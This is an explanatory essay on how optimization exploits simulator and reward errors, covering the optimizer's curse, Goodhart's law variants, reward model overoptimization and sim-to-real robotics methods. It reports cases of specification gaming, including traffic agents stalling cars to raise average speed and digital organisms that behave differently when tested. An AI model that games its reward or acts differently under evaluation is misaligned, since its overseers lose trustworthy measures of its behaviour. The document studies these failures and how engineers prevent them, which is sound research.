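A search can exploit a simulator's errors without any information about them, because it simply picks the candidate with the highest score. A candidate can score highly because it is good or because the simulator's errors raise its score, and for the winner it is usually some of both. How much each contributes depends on how large and how common the errors are, and on how many candidates the search tries.

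### The error in a winning score

Write each candidate's score as its true quality plus an error:

$$s = q + e$$

Here $q$ is the score the behaviour would earn on the real system, and $e$ is the amount the simulator adds to or subtracts from that score. Suppose that $q$ and $e$ vary independently across candidates and are normally distributed with mean zero and variances $\sigma_q^2$ and $\sigma_e^2$.

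For normal quantities, the expected error at a given score is proportional to the score. The slope is the covariance of error and score divided by the variance of the score. The covariance is $\sigma_e^2$, because the quality part of the score is unrelated to the error, and the variance of the score is the sum of the two variances. So

$$\mathbb{E}[e \mid s] = \frac{\sigma_e^2}{\sigma_q^2+\sigma_e^2}\; s$$

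Since the average score is zero, $s$ is also the candidate's lead over the average, and the fraction is the share of that lead due to error.

If quality and error each have a variance of 1, error makes up half of the best candidate's score on average, and scores have a standard deviation of $\sqrt2$, about 1.41. The best of 10 draws from a bell curve is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the best of 10 candidates scores about 2.2, of which 1.1 is quality and 1.1 is error. The best of 1,000 is on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean and scores about 4.6, of which 2.3 is quality and 2.3 is error.

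A search a hundred times larger picks up about twice as much error, but also about twice as much quality. The winner's score overstates its quality by 2.3 points instead of 1.1, but the winner is still better than the one the smaller search found. The share of the winner's lead over the average candidate that comes from error depends on the simulator's accuracy. It is 20% if the standard deviation of the errors is half that of quality, and 80% if it is twice that of quality.

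Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The optimizer's curse*, showed that the option with the highest estimated value will on average turn out worse than its estimate, even if none of the estimates is biased. Decision analysts call this disappointment the optimizer's curse. In their simplest example, quoted in the online entry *Optimizer's curse*, three alternatives are all truly worth zero and each estimate has a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates is on average 0.85 too high.

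The curse weakens when the alternatives' true values differ, because a clearly better one tends to be chosen on merit. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected that paper's figures after finding a mistake in their simulation. When the true values are one standard deviation apart, the expected disappointment is 0.54, not 0.22 as first published, and the best alternative is chosen 73% of the time. When they are three standard deviations apart, the expected disappointment is 0.07 and the best alternative is chosen 98% of the time.

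Their remedy is to adjust each estimate using Bayesian methods, which in this model pull it towards the average. If true quality and simulator error have equal variances, the adjustment halves each score's distance from the average. The same candidate still wins, but the forecast of its quality is now right on average. If the simulator is less accurate for some candidates than for others, their scores shrink more, and the winner can change. The method requires knowing how the errors are distributed, and it doesn't account for a bug that nobody has noticed.

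### One rare bug

Now give the same simulator a bug that affects 1 candidate in 10,000 at random. It adds 20 points to the score and does nothing for true quality. The chance that a search of $n$ candidates includes at least one with the bug is

$$1-(1-0.0001)^n$$

which is 1% for 100 candidates and over 99.99% for 100,000. Any affected candidate practically always wins, since the best of 100,000 ordinary ones scores only about 6.2.

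| Candidates tried | Chance of finding the bug | Winner's expected quality, no bug in the simulator | Winner's expected quality, with the bug |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 1% | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 2.3 | 2.1 |
| 10,000 | 63% | 2.7 | 1.1 |
| 30,000 | 95% | 2.9 | 0.7 |
| 100,000 | over 99.99% | 3.1 | 1.1 |
| 1,000,000 | practically 100% | 3.4 | 1.8 |

A search of 100,000 candidates includes about ten that trigger the bug, and the winner is the best of those ten. It scores about 22, but its true quality is about the same as that of the winner of a ten-candidate search in a simulator without the bug.

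Quality recovers in the last two rows because the search has more affected candidates to choose from. The recovery depends on the bug doing no harm beyond adding false points, and real exploits are seldom that harmless. For example, a policy that walks well only inside a learned model falls over outside it. If the bug also made every affected candidate 5 points worse, without the loss showing in its score, the winner of the million-candidate search would have a true quality of about −3.2.

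A bug also has to raise scores enough to change which candidate wins. In a search of 100,000 candidates, ten of which are affected by the bug, the best affected candidate beats the best of the others only if the bug is worth more than about 4 points. In a search of a million, a hundred candidates are affected and one of them is likely to be very good or very lucky as well, so the threshold drops to about 3.3 points. Stronger search therefore finds rarer bugs and can also exploit slightly smaller ones.

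### Four ways for a score to come apart from its goal

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it to try to control something, which became known as Goodhart's law. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms that people tend to conflate under that name.

Regressional Goodhart is the same effect as the optimizer's curse. Selecting for a high score also selects for the noise in that score, and this happens with any inexact score.

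In extremal Goodhart, selection moves into a region where the usual relationship between score and goal no longer holds. The score may rest on a simplification that was accurate only for the cases people had looked at. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a fitted curve that leaves out higher-order terms because they are small in the observed range. Euler integration fails similarly, because its error is negligible for slow paddling but enormous for twitching. The relationship may instead change past some boundary, as when a wind gauge reads too low above the speed it was built for. Similarly, the penalties in Feldt's aircraft simulator worked until a force was no longer a valid number.

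Causal Goodhart happens when an action changes the score without affecting the goal. Lehman and colleagues describe an evolutionary system for repairing buggy programs, which scored each candidate by how closely its output matched a set of target files. One candidate deleted the target files. The test then gave every candidate a perfect score, though the programs were still broken.

Adversarial Goodhart requires another agent with goals of its own. The closest example in the same collection is an experiment in which Charles Ofria tried to stop digital organisms from evolving to replicate faster. His system paused at each mutation, measured the mutant in a separate test environment, and deleted it if it replicated faster than its parent. Replication rates eventually rose anyway, because the organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they received the inputs used in the test. Ofria then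 made the test inputs match those of the normal environment, and the organisms evolved to sometimes skip the tasks that sped up their replication, so a fraction of them always passed the test. "Adversarial" describes only the effect here, since the organisms knew nothing of Ofria's plan and those that got past his filter and replicated faster left more copies.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) treats regressional Goodhart as the easiest of the four types of Goodhart effect to beat, because a Bayesian correction deals with it. Extremal Goodhart is harder to anticipate, since behaviour changes sharply as the system is scaled up. In the table above, a search stopped at 100 candidates would show almost no difference between the simulators with and without the bug.

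### Why the shape of the errors matters

Whether more search keeps helping depends on how quickly large errors become rare. If a candidate's score is its quality plus an error, and both follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, then quality and error are about ten billion times as likely to both exceed 5 as the error alone is to exceed 10. Candidates that score 10 are therefore very good.

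Now let the error exceed any value $x$ above 1 with probability $1/x^3$. One in 1,000 candidates has an error above 10, which makes them more than 400,000 times as common as candidates whose quality and error both exceed 5. Nearly every candidate with a score of 10 now has ordinary quality and a huge error.

A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove two general results for independent quality and error. If the error's tail is light enough and quality has no upper limit, raising the score a candidate must reach raises expected quality without limit. If the error's tail is heavy, and sufficiently heavier than quality's, expected quality returns to the average for unselected candidates as the required score rises. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application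 to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) also find that the tail determines the outcome. They distinguish a weak Goodhart's law, where excessive optimization is useless, from a strong one, where it does harm.

By this definition the 20-point bug is light-tailed because it never adds more than 20 points, which is why quality recovered at the bottom of the table. Suppose the simulator instead had bugs of every size, including the 20-point bug, one that adds 200 points and appears in 1 in a million candidates, another that adds 2,000 points and appears in 1 in 100 million, and so on. Each increase in search would then find a bigger bug that only a handful of candidates had, so the search would have few candidates among which to select for quality.

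Errors in a physics engine may have heavy tails. For example, the drag-free flipper gains energy under Euler integration with a step of 0.01 s. Suppose flipper frequencies across a population follow the positive half of a bell curve with a scale of 10 rad/s. About 1 creature in 3 exceeds 10 rad/s, and its energy grows by a factor of at least 2.7 in a second. About 1 in 22 exceeds 20 rad/s, where the factor is at least 50, and 1 in 370 exceeds 30 rad/s, where it is at least 5,500. Raising the frequency by half, from 20 to 30 rad/s, therefore multiplies the energy gain by more than 100. Drag removes some of this energy, and stability checks like those of Taylor and Massey cut off the extreme cases, so an engine in use may have much lighter tails than its integrator would produce alone.

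A reward model is a neural network trained to predict which of two answers a human would prefer, and developers use its output as the reward for training chatbots. Kwa and colleagues measured how one reward model scored 16,000 chatbot answers and found that the scores were close to normally distributed. They also searched directly for text with extreme scores but found only modest ones. They take this as a sign that the errors are light-tailed too, though they could search only a tiny fraction of all possible text.

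Even if errors have light tails, stronger selection can stop improving quality when the size of the error depends on quality. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which quality follows a bell curve, candidates with middling quality (between −1 and 1) have errors with a standard deviation of 2, and all the others have no error. The score is unbiased at every level of quality. But a very high score is much more likely to come from a large error than from high quality, and only middling candidates have errors, so the top scorers come from the middling group. (They say the quality of the top scorers tends to 0. The limit should be 1, since the better middling candidates need smaller errors to reach the same score, but selection stops helping either way.) Something similar probably holds for simulators, whose errors are largest for strange behaviour that nobody tested.

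### What happens when researchers vary the strength of the search

The essay *Setting ourselves up for exploitation* describes a simulated cheetah that its author's team trained to run. The team tuned the learning algorithm's settings automatically, and the resulting cheetah broke the simulation. The essay attributes such exploits to optimizing too hard. This is only one case, and the essay gives no count of exploits before and after tuning.

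Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) ran a more systematic test in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They used four simulated tasks, which were controlling cars in traffic, setting COVID restrictions, giving insulin to a diabetic patient, and playing the Atari game Riverraid. They wrote nine flawed rewards for these tasks and paired each with a "true" reward that they never used in training. They varied how capable the agents were, mainly by making the networks a hundred to ten thousand times larger. In some tasks they also trained the agents for longer, gave them finer control, or improved their observations.

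With five of the nine rewards, more capable agents earned a lower true reward, and in four of those cases the drop was abrupt. In one traffic task, cars from a slip road had to merge onto a highway. The true goal was a short average commute, but the flawed reward was high average speed. Smaller networks learned to merge, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Networks above a certain size instead stopped their cars on the slip road. The many cars on the highway then kept their speed, so the average rose even though the stopped cars never merged.

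Most of the flawed rewards correlated positively with the true reward, even for the trained agents that scored badly on the true reward. A designer who checked the correlation on ordinary behaviour would probably have been satisfied.

Pan and colleagues wrote the flaws themselves, so five out of nine does not estimate how often flawed rewards cause trouble. The count also depends on what they treat as the true reward. In the insulin task, larger networks reduced the patient's medical risk, as they were rewarded for doing. Pan and colleagues count this as misalignment because they take the viewpoint of a patient who wants the cheapest treatment, and the extra insulin cost more than the emergency visits it prevented. The count depends on how they measure capability, too. One of the Riverraid rewards is not among the five, but when they trained an agent for longer on a reward with the same kind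 of flaw, its true reward rose and then fell.

Nearly all of these are flaws in the reward, not in the simulated world. The exception came up by accident in Riverraid, where agents earned reward for staying alive while shooting as little as possible. Some agents found a bug that stops the plane at the start of the level while the game clock keeps running, so they survived without flying anywhere. The paper does not connect this bug to network size. Otherwise, the larger networks in that task flew better and earned more true reward.

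Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect of search much more finely, using language models. Because human judgements are expensive, they used a large reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of a human judge. They trained smaller reward models to imitate it, optimized against a small one, and recorded the scores the large one gave the results. One of their methods, generating $n$ answers and keeping the one the small model scores highest, is almost exactly the selection model above.

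The true score first rose with $n$ and then fell. They fitted it with a simple curve:

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}}$$

Here $d$ measures how far selection has moved the answers from the model's usual ones, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model. The peak is at $d=\alpha/(2\beta)$. The formula was chosen using data up to $n=1{,}000$, and it held when tested up to $n=60{,}000$. Sampling sixty times as many answers raises $d$ only from about 2.4 to 3.2.

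Gao and colleagues also derive the formula for the error's share given at the start of this section, and note that normally distributed noise cannot make true quality fall. They attribute most of the decline to extremal Goodhart. Kwa and colleagues found light tails in the reward models they tested, and suspect that the errors depend on quality.

Two results don't fit a simple rule that stronger optimizers exploit more. The decline was smooth and predictable, whereas Pan and colleagues had found sudden drops. Each point on the curve averages over many prompts, which would hide a sudden drop on any one of them. Gao and colleagues also found that a policy with 6 billion parameters did not over-optimize more than one with 1.2 billion. The larger policy started better and gained less, but its true score peaked at almost the same $d$, with almost the same gap between the two scores.

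"Stronger" search clearly covers several different things. In the language model experiment, trying more answers increased the error and using a larger network didn't, though the experiment included only two network sizes, so the evidence on size is thin. In the traffic simulation, larger networks caused the trouble. One possible reason for the difference is that the traffic agents learned from scratch, and a small network may have been unable to learn the exploit at all, whereas both language models could already write almost anything.

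### Where real search departs from the model

The calculations with 10 or 100,000 candidates treat each one as a separate random draw. In evolution, as Manheim and Garrabrant note, the candidates in one generation depend on which ones survived the last. Thompson's tone-discriminator run tested 250,000 of the roughly $10^{542}$ circuits that its 1,800 bits allow. Separate random draws would almost certainly not have found a circuit that worked perfectly. Evolution found one because circuits that partly worked scored a little better than those that didn't work at all.

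A search that keeps improvements can find an exploit much faster than random draws if partial progress toward the exploit raises the score. Suppose an exploit requires 20 particular bits of the genome to be set correctly. Random draws would take about a million tries on average, since $2^{20}$ is 1,048,576. If each correct bit raises the score slightly, a search that flips one random bit at a time and keeps the improvements needs only about 60 tries. If the score rises only when all 20 bits are correct, that search also needs about a million tries, because it has no partial improvements to keep.

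An exploit's rarity among random candidates is a poor guide to whether a search will find it, because a search can reach a rare exploit through a series of small gains in score. Sims's swimmers scored slightly higher with every increase in twitching frequency, while box surfing in hide-and-seek earned no reward until its last step. Even a very strong search could miss a bug if no path of rising scores leads to it.

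A further influence on what a search finds is how much of the search space each solution takes up. Watson and Ficici's light-seeking robots, which spun their way to the lamp, are a good example. Evolution set the strengths of the connections between each robot's two light sensors and its wheels. The researchers wanted to know whether it would find the classic hand-made design, which comes from Valentino Braitenberg's book *Vehicles* and has each sensor drive the wheel on the opposite side. Lehman and colleagues report that only a tiny part of the possible settings gives the delicate balance this design needs. Spinning takes up an extremely large part, and small changes tighten or loosen the curve, so evolution could easily improve on a rough version. (Some of the robots backed into the light while facing the dark.)

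A solution that many genomes produce is likely to be in the first random population, and it also survives copying better. If every bit has a 1% chance of changing when a genome is copied, a behaviour that needs 20 exact bits survives in 82% of copies, while one that needs 200 survives in only 13%. To keep its numbers steady, the second behaviour has to leave more than seven times as many offspring as its rivals, so a precise exploit can arise and then disappear even though it scores best.

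None of this consistently favours honest solutions. Spinning was honest, but Lehman and colleagues say that exploiting a loophole is often functionally simpler than doing what the experimenter wanted. Simple behaviours tend to take up more of the search space. For example, a creature needs coordinated joints to walk but only height to fall over.

A population can also settle on one solution early. Most new candidates are then slight variations on it, so running the search for longer tests few that are very different. Restarting from a new random population tests many more. Two searches that test the same number of candidates can therefore have very different chances of finding a rare bug.

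## How are exploits prevented, and why do robots trained in simulation still work?

Engineers now run far larger searches than Sims did, in simulators they know are inaccurate, and many of the resulting policies work on real machines. *SUGAR* (2026) describes a humanoid robot whose policy was trained entirely in simulation, guided by videos of people. The real robot attempted six tasks ten times each and succeeded in 46 of the 60 attempts: sitting down on a chair (9), picking up a bottle (9), standing a bottle up (8), kicking a box (7), carrying a box (7) and pushing a box (6).

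Search exploits a simulator error only if doing so raises the score. Engineers can therefore repair the error, make it too unreliable to exploit, penalise behaviour that probably won't transfer to the real robot, or keep the policy away from situations where the simulator is wrong. Most working robots combine several of these methods, so it is hard to tell how much each contributes.

### Patching and rerunning

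The oldest method is to watch the winning behaviour, repair the fault it exploits, and run the search again, as Sims did with the twitching swimmers. After the repair, the exploit no longer earns any reward, so the search returns the best remaining behaviour. *Too Much of a Good Thing* (Morgenstein, Masetty and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard version of this method for humanoid robots. Engineers train a policy in simulation, run it on the real robot, compare recordings from the simulation and the robot, correct the simulated robot, and train again.

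This works well when a simulator has only a few faults that a search can reach. Suppose a search of $n$ independent candidates finds no bug at all. If a bug affected 3 in every $n$ candidates, the chance of missing it would be

$$\left(1-\frac{3}{n}\right)^{n} \approx e^{-3} \approx 5\%$$

If a search of 100,000 candidates finds no exploits, that is fairly good evidence that any remaining bug affects fewer than 3 in 100,000. But a search of 10 million could still include up to 300 affected candidates. So a simulator that engineers have patched until one search finds no exploits may still be exploitable in a larger search. Evolution and reinforcement learning can also reach a rare bug through a series of small gains, so the real guarantee is weaker than this.

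The number of rounds of patching varies a lot. Sims needed a couple of repairs and the humanoid team led by Amigo needed seven rounds, while the physicists working with Punch gave up after one. Patching also depends on someone noticing that the winning solution exploits a fault.

### Making an error too unreliable to use

Other methods work on errors that nobody has found yet. In *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope-of-Noise Hypothesis* (1997), Jakobi proposed one that uses noise. Some features of a simulation correspond to something real, such as the rough distance at which a sensor detects a wall. Others are arbitrary choices the programmer had to make. Jakobi proposed varying the arbitrary features so much from trial to trial that no controller could score reliably by depending on them. The features with a real counterpart are also varied, but less, because the simulator has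 them only approximately right.

A controller that still scores well in every trial must be relying on the real features. Jakobi tested this on a robot at the University of Sussex that moves along a gantry. Evolution in simulation produced controllers that could tell a triangle from a square by sight and steer towards the triangle. Jakobi reports that controllers reliably fit in simulation were extremely robust on the real robot, even in very noisy conditions.

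Domain randomization applies the same idea to reinforcement learning. The program draws a new version of the simulator for each episode, with a different friction or mass, for example, and training raises the average score over all the versions:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\xi}\left[J_{\xi}(\pi)\right]$$

Here $\xi$ stands for one version of the simulator. Suppose an exploit works in a share $p$ of the versions, where it gains $B$ points over honest behaviour, and fails in the rest, where it loses $C$ points. It raises the average only if

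$$p > \frac{C}{B+C}$$

In a single fixed simulator, any exploit that works is worth using. When the simulator is randomized, an exploit that gains as many points when it works as it loses when it fails has to work in more than half of the versions to raise the average score. But if it gains 20 points when it works and loses only 5 when it fails, it raises the average as long as it works in more than a fifth of them. So the variation has to break the exploit in most versions, and each failure has to lose a lot of points. Jakobi's requirement that controllers score reliably is stricter than requiring a good average.

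### OpenAI's robot hand

The best-known test of domain randomization is in *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues, 2018). The OpenAI team trained a policy to turn a block in the palm of a five-fingered robot hand until it reached a target orientation. Each time it did, a new target appeared. The team counted the targets reached until the hand dropped the block, spent 80 seconds on one target, or reached 50 targets.

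The team listed ways in which its simulator, built with MuJoCo, was crude. It applied torque directly at the joints, although tendons move the real hand's fingers, and it treated the soft fingertips as rigid. The team therefore varied friction by up to 30% up or down, masses by up to 50%, and joint damping by a factor of up to about three. They added delays, slack in the motors, tracking markers that froze for a moment, and small random pushes on the block. They also withheld the readings from the hand's own touch sensors from the policy, because they could not simulate them well.

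To find out which of these additions mattered, they trained five policies and gave each one ten trials on the real hand.

| Training in simulation | Median targets reached on the real hand |
|---|---|
| All randomizations | 13 |
| No noise in the observations | 8.5 |
| No variation in the physics | 2 |
| No delays, slack or other added effects | 2 |
| No randomization at all | 0 |

With all randomizations, the hand reached 50 targets in one trial and only 1 in another. The experiment also tested only one policy per row, so the order of the middle rows could easily change if it were repeated. The difference between the top and bottom rows is much less likely to be luck, because the policy without randomization never reached more than 6 targets.

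Andrychowicz and colleagues did not trace the failures to particular exploits. A policy can fail on a real hand because it relied on a simulator error that made the task easier, or because it tuned its movements to one exact value of friction. Randomization discourages both, so readers can't tell from the table how much each contributed to the failures.

Randomization required much more search. A policy took about 3 simulated years (roughly 1.5 hours of computing) to learn the task in the plain simulator, and about 100 simulated years (roughly 50 hours) to do equally well in the randomized one. More search does not always lead to more exploitation, since the policy trained with randomization worked far better on the real hand. Its extra search went into coping with many versions of the physics.

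Memory also helped the policy by letting its network carry information from one moment to the next. After 5 seconds of handling a block, the network's internal state indicated in 80% of cases whether the block was larger or smaller than average. The policy could therefore adjust to the version of the simulation it was in, and presumably to the real hand too. A policy without memory reached a median of only 3.5 targets.

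The policy still did worse on the real hand, where it reached a median of 13 targets, than in simulation, where it reached 50, the maximum. With a ball, the hand managed only a few rotations, perhaps because the team hadn't varied any of the settings for rolling.

Randomization protects only against errors that the variation covers, which is why it did not stop box surfing in hide-and-seek. *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026) reports a similar limit on real hardware. Its humanoid, TOCABI, had to walk across a soft gym mat 6 cm thick. The policies trained with ordinary domain randomization all fell. Other policies were trained with disturbances injected directly into the joint torques, which also exposed them to errors that no single simulator setting describes, and all of them crossed the mat.

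### Scoring candidates by how well they will transfer

Randomization treats every candidate alike, but some behaviours depend on inaccurate simulated physics much more than others. A slow walk may look the same in simulation and in reality, while a hop that depends on the exact stiffness of the floor does not. *Crossing the Reality Gap* (Mouret, Koos and Doncieux, 2013) describes a method that gives each candidate a second score for how closely its simulated behaviour is likely to match the real one.

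The program runs only a few candidates on the robot, because running them all would make the simulator unnecessary. It measures how much each real run differs from the simulated one, then fits a function that predicts this mismatch for the other candidates from a short description of each. The search looks for candidates that perform well in simulation and have a low predicted mismatch.

If a gait covers 1.2 m in simulation but only 0.2 m on the robot, the program gives similar gaits a poor transfer score, even those that never ran on the robot. The exploit still scores higher on simulated distance, but a gait that covers 0.8 m in both simulation and reality scores higher on transfer, which an ordinary search would ignore. The uncertainty penalties for learned models work similarly, but they rely on disagreement between networks instead of real trials.

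The transfer score is also an estimate, so search will tend to favour candidates whose transfer it overestimates. Further tests on the robot can correct this if they include the current top-scoring candidates. The method also only chooses among behaviours that already do well in simulation, which is harder to fix. If a gait would work well on the robot but the simulator wrongly predicts a fall, neither score will lead the search to select it.

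### Fitting the simulator to real measurements

Engineers can also use real trials to make the simulator itself more accurate. In *CLASH*, He, Guo and colleagues (2026) did this for collisions, using a robot arm that strikes a block to push it across a table. They first trained a small neural network to reproduce 100,000 collisions simulated in MuJoCo. They then recorded 10 real collisions and adjusted the network's friction and damping settings until its predictions fitted them. Finally, they trained the network itself on the same recordings for only 10 steps, because longer training would have fitted it to the quirks of those 10 collisions. The finished network calculated collisions between objects, and MuJoCo calculated everything else.

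For a half-cylinder block, using data from 10 real collisions to correct the simulator raised the share of real collisions predicted to within 10% from 64% to 76%. A network trained only on those 10 collisions reached 42%, so the simulator was a useful starting point despite its errors.

The team then trained one pushing policy in each simulator and ran both on the real arm.

| Route for the block | Policy trained in plain MuJoCo | Policy trained in the corrected simulator |
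|---|---|---|
| Easiest | 4 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Medium | 2 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Hardest | 1 of 10 | 5 of 10 |

Ten trials are too few to conclude much about any one route, but 18 successes in 30 against 7 in 30 is a clear difference between these two policies. Training several policies in each simulator would show how much of that difference was due to the simulators.

The correction did not fix everything. In a separate test, the arm had to knock a block into a chosen pose with a single hit. Square blocks still ended up about 70° from the intended angle on average, probably because the simulator gets the friction of a twisting block wrong.

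Fitting a simulator to real data also requires recordings of the relevant behaviour. *Simulator Adaptation for Sim-to-Real Learning of Legged Locomotion via Proprioceptive Distribution Matching* (2026) describes a method that adjusts the simulator until a legged robot's simulated sensor readings resemble its real ones. The method failed on the humanoid Digit. Under the original policy, Digit fell whenever it tried to walk backwards, so the recordings contained no backward walking. No adjustment of the simulator reproduced those falls, and Digit fell in the same way with policies retrained in the adjusted simulator. The learned simulator had a similar gap, because its training data contained no falls.

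### Limiting what the policy may command

If engineers know where a simulator is accurate, they can keep the policy within that region. Maloney, Ramchandani and colleagues used this approach in *All You Need Is Low Fidelity* (2026) to train a soft robotic fish with a single motor and a flexible tail.

Their fluid model was deliberately simple. It calculated the force on the fish from the speed of each part at that moment and kept no record of how the water was already moving, so it had no wake. If a tail swings with amplitude $A$ at frequency $f$, the thrust in such a model is

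$$F \propto (2\pi f A)^2$$

In simulation, a 40° swing once a second and a 4° flutter ten times a second give the same thrust, and policies with unrestricted control of the motor learned to flutter. In real water, a fish gets its thrust from swirls that its tail sheds, and Maloney and colleagues expected the flutter to work less well there.

To prevent the exploit, the team let the policy choose only the settings of a rhythmic signal, such as its frequency, size and offset. They capped the frequency at 4 Hz, the top of the range over which they had measured the real fish to set up the model. Capping the tail's speed instead would not have helped, because the policy can reach the same speed with a smaller, faster movement. The team also randomized the strength of the fluid forces, but this can't help much because every version of the model still treats the two strokes as equal.

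The team ran the resulting policy on the physical robot fish in an outdoor pool, without retraining. The fish came within 5 cm of a fixed target in 11 of 22 runs and within 20 cm in 13. In 8 further runs, somebody disturbed the fish, for example by prodding it with a stick, and it still came within 20 cm in 7. The fish beat its tail slowly, at about 1.3 Hz. The team placed the targets by hand, so these figures don't measure how well the fish would do on targets chosen at random.

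Maloney and colleagues credit the transfer to the restriction, but they acknowledge that they never ran an unrestricted policy on the fish, so this explanation is untested. The flutter might have worked in the pool, and even if it had failed, the water might not have been the reason. The simulated motor followed commands almost perfectly, while the real one is weak and slow and could not have reproduced such a rapid oscillation. A mistake in the settings also raised the frequency cap to 6 Hz on the real fish, so the restriction was not quite the intended one. The pool runs do show that a policy trained in a fluid model with no wake can control a real fish.

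Kim, Saito and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing a restriction in *ConCent*. Their robot arm had to fit a 40 mm block into a 42 mm square hole, which leaves 1 mm on each side. A search in simulation can succeed at such a task through contacts that would never happen in reality, such as a corner of the block sinking slightly into the rim.

The team recorded one real demonstration. They used evolutionary search to adjust the shapes of the simulated objects until replaying the demonstration in simulation moved the block as it had moved in reality. They used the replay to identify which surfaces touched and in what order. They then rewarded the policy for reproducing these contacts, so it got no reward for a contact that the real robot had never made. The policy could still choose its own movements and start from other positions, which gave it more freedom than copying the demonstration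 would have.

On the real robot, the policy inserted the block in 16 of 20 attempts. A policy trained with neither the adjusted shapes nor the contact reward succeeded 6 times. One trained with the adjusted shapes but an ordinary reward for getting the block into the hole succeeded 10 times. One trained with the contact reward but the original shapes succeeded only 4 times, which suggests that rewarding the right contacts helps little if the simulator puts them in the wrong place.

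Unlike the fish study, this one ran the unrestricted policy on the real machine. But it covers only one task, and Kim and colleagues do not count how many of the 14 failures came from unrealistic contacts and how many from ordinary misalignment. The simulator was also far from exact after the adjustment, with the block in the replay on average 9.1 mm from its real position, compared with 13.1 mm before. A policy that reacts to what happens can evidently succeed even when the simulator's errors are much larger than the gap it has to hit.

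### What these methods cost

A policy that has to work in every version of a simulator may become too cautious for any of them. On a level floor, a robot can accelerate without slipping at up to $\mu g$, where $\mu$ is the friction coefficient and $g$ is gravity. If training varies $\mu$ between 0.4 and 1.2 and the policy can't tell which floor it is on, it has to stay below $0.4g$, even on a floor that would allow three times as much. Morgenstein and colleagues say that engineers have largely given up heavy randomization for this reason and now prefer to measure the robot carefully. That claim seems too strong, since several of the recent robots described here, including the fish, were still trained with randomization.

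Realism can also make a task harder to learn. Reinforcement learning usually explores by adding random offsets to the joints' target positions, and a controller turns each offset into a torque. A heavier robot needs a stiffer controller to hold itself up. According to Morgenstein and colleagues, if every length grows by a factor $c$, the stiffness has to grow as $c^4$, but the motors' maximum torque grows only as $c^3$. A robot twice as large needs 16 times the stiffness but has only 8 times the torque, so an offset half as large pushes its motors to their limits, and many of the trials teach the policy little. Engineers can lower the stiffness in simulation to make learning easier, but the policy then transfers badly to the real robot.

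Once a company has spent months matching a simulator to its robot, switching to another simulator means redoing most of that work. Morgenstein and colleagues call this simulator lock-in.

One proposed method trains the robot in two stages. A policy first learns in an easy simulator with no joint friction, no delays and no limits on torque or speed, while a network learns to predict the robot's next pose. A second policy then trains in a simulator that engineers have checked against the hardware, and earns reward for matching the predicted poses. The first policy may well learn movements that no real motor could make, but the second earns reward only for those it can reproduce under realistic limits.

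The team used this two-stage method to make Apptronik's humanoid Apollo walk. Several members work for Apptronik, and the paper supports its argument with one case study and reports no success rates. It makes a good case that realism has drawbacks, but it doesn't measure how large they are or how often the method avoids them.

### What the successes share

In most of these projects, the engineers could list their simulator's main errors. For a walking robot, these include errors in friction, delays, the weight of each part and motor strength. A short list of known errors lets engineers choose what to vary or measure. The OpenAI team's list was longer, but they still knew about the tendons and soft fingertips before they started.

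The engineers could also test on the real machine at little cost, and a bad policy failed in an obvious way. A robot that falls or drops a block shows within seconds that something is wrong, and nobody has to trust the simulated score. (Cheap is relative. The OpenAI hand broke so often that repairs held up the measurements.)

Published success rates therefore describe policies after problems found during development have been corrected. *AGILE* (2026) reports that all five of its humanoid tasks, including standing up and dancing, worked on real robots. During development, the main problems were badly modelled motors and contacts, and aggressive policies whose movements real motors could not follow. The team fixed these with randomization and with training terms that discourage such movements. They judged the final results by watching the robots, and the paper gives no success rates on hardware.

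Programs need testing on the real robot because their scores in simulation don't reliably show which will work best there. *HuGo* (2026) used a language model to write control programs for a Unitree G1 humanoid. For each of two tasks, the team took the three programs with the highest success rates in simulation and ran each 15 times on the robot. The best program for one task succeeded in 93.3% of trials and the best for the other in 66.7%, both close to their simulated rates. Some of the other programs succeeded less often than they had in simulation. The best figures are slightly inflated because the team chose them after seeing the real results, but anyone deploying such a robot can also test several programs and keep the best.

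*Zero-HLM* (2026) found that simulation can even rank policies in the wrong order. A humanoid policy trained on simulated data succeeded in 39% of simulated trials and 35% of real ones. Another policy, trained on real data, succeeded in 31% of simulated trials and 40% of real ones. The simulator was off by only 4 and 9 points, but someone who relied on it would have chosen the policy that did worse in reality. The difference in real trials is only 5 points, so it could be due to chance.

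### Where contact still causes trouble

Handling objects has been harder to transfer from simulation to real robots than walking. A walking robot mostly touches the ground with its feet, and the ground is usually hard. A hand touches an object at many points at once, the object may be soft, and a slight change in where a finger lands can decide whether the object slips. *Closing the Reality Gap* (2025), from a team at ByteDance, gives these as the reasons training in simulation has spread more slowly for hands than for legs.

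The ByteDance team made progress by simulating touch, which OpenAI had left out. Their five-fingered hand has 120 touch sensors on each fingertip. Instead of calculating how the rubber deforms, the simulator estimates the force on each sensor from how far it has sunk into the object. On the real hand, the policy turned an object to its target an average of 25.1 times in a row over ten trials. Without touch information, the average was 1.1. These numbers can't be compared with OpenAI's, because the object in ByteDance's task had to turn only about a fixed axis.

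Some of the improvement came from how the object's orientation was described to the policy, rather than from better physics. When the team used four numbers instead of six, the average fell from 25.1 to 2.9. The six-number description changes smoothly as the object turns, which makes it easier for a network to learn from. An apparent reality gap can therefore come from the choice of input format.

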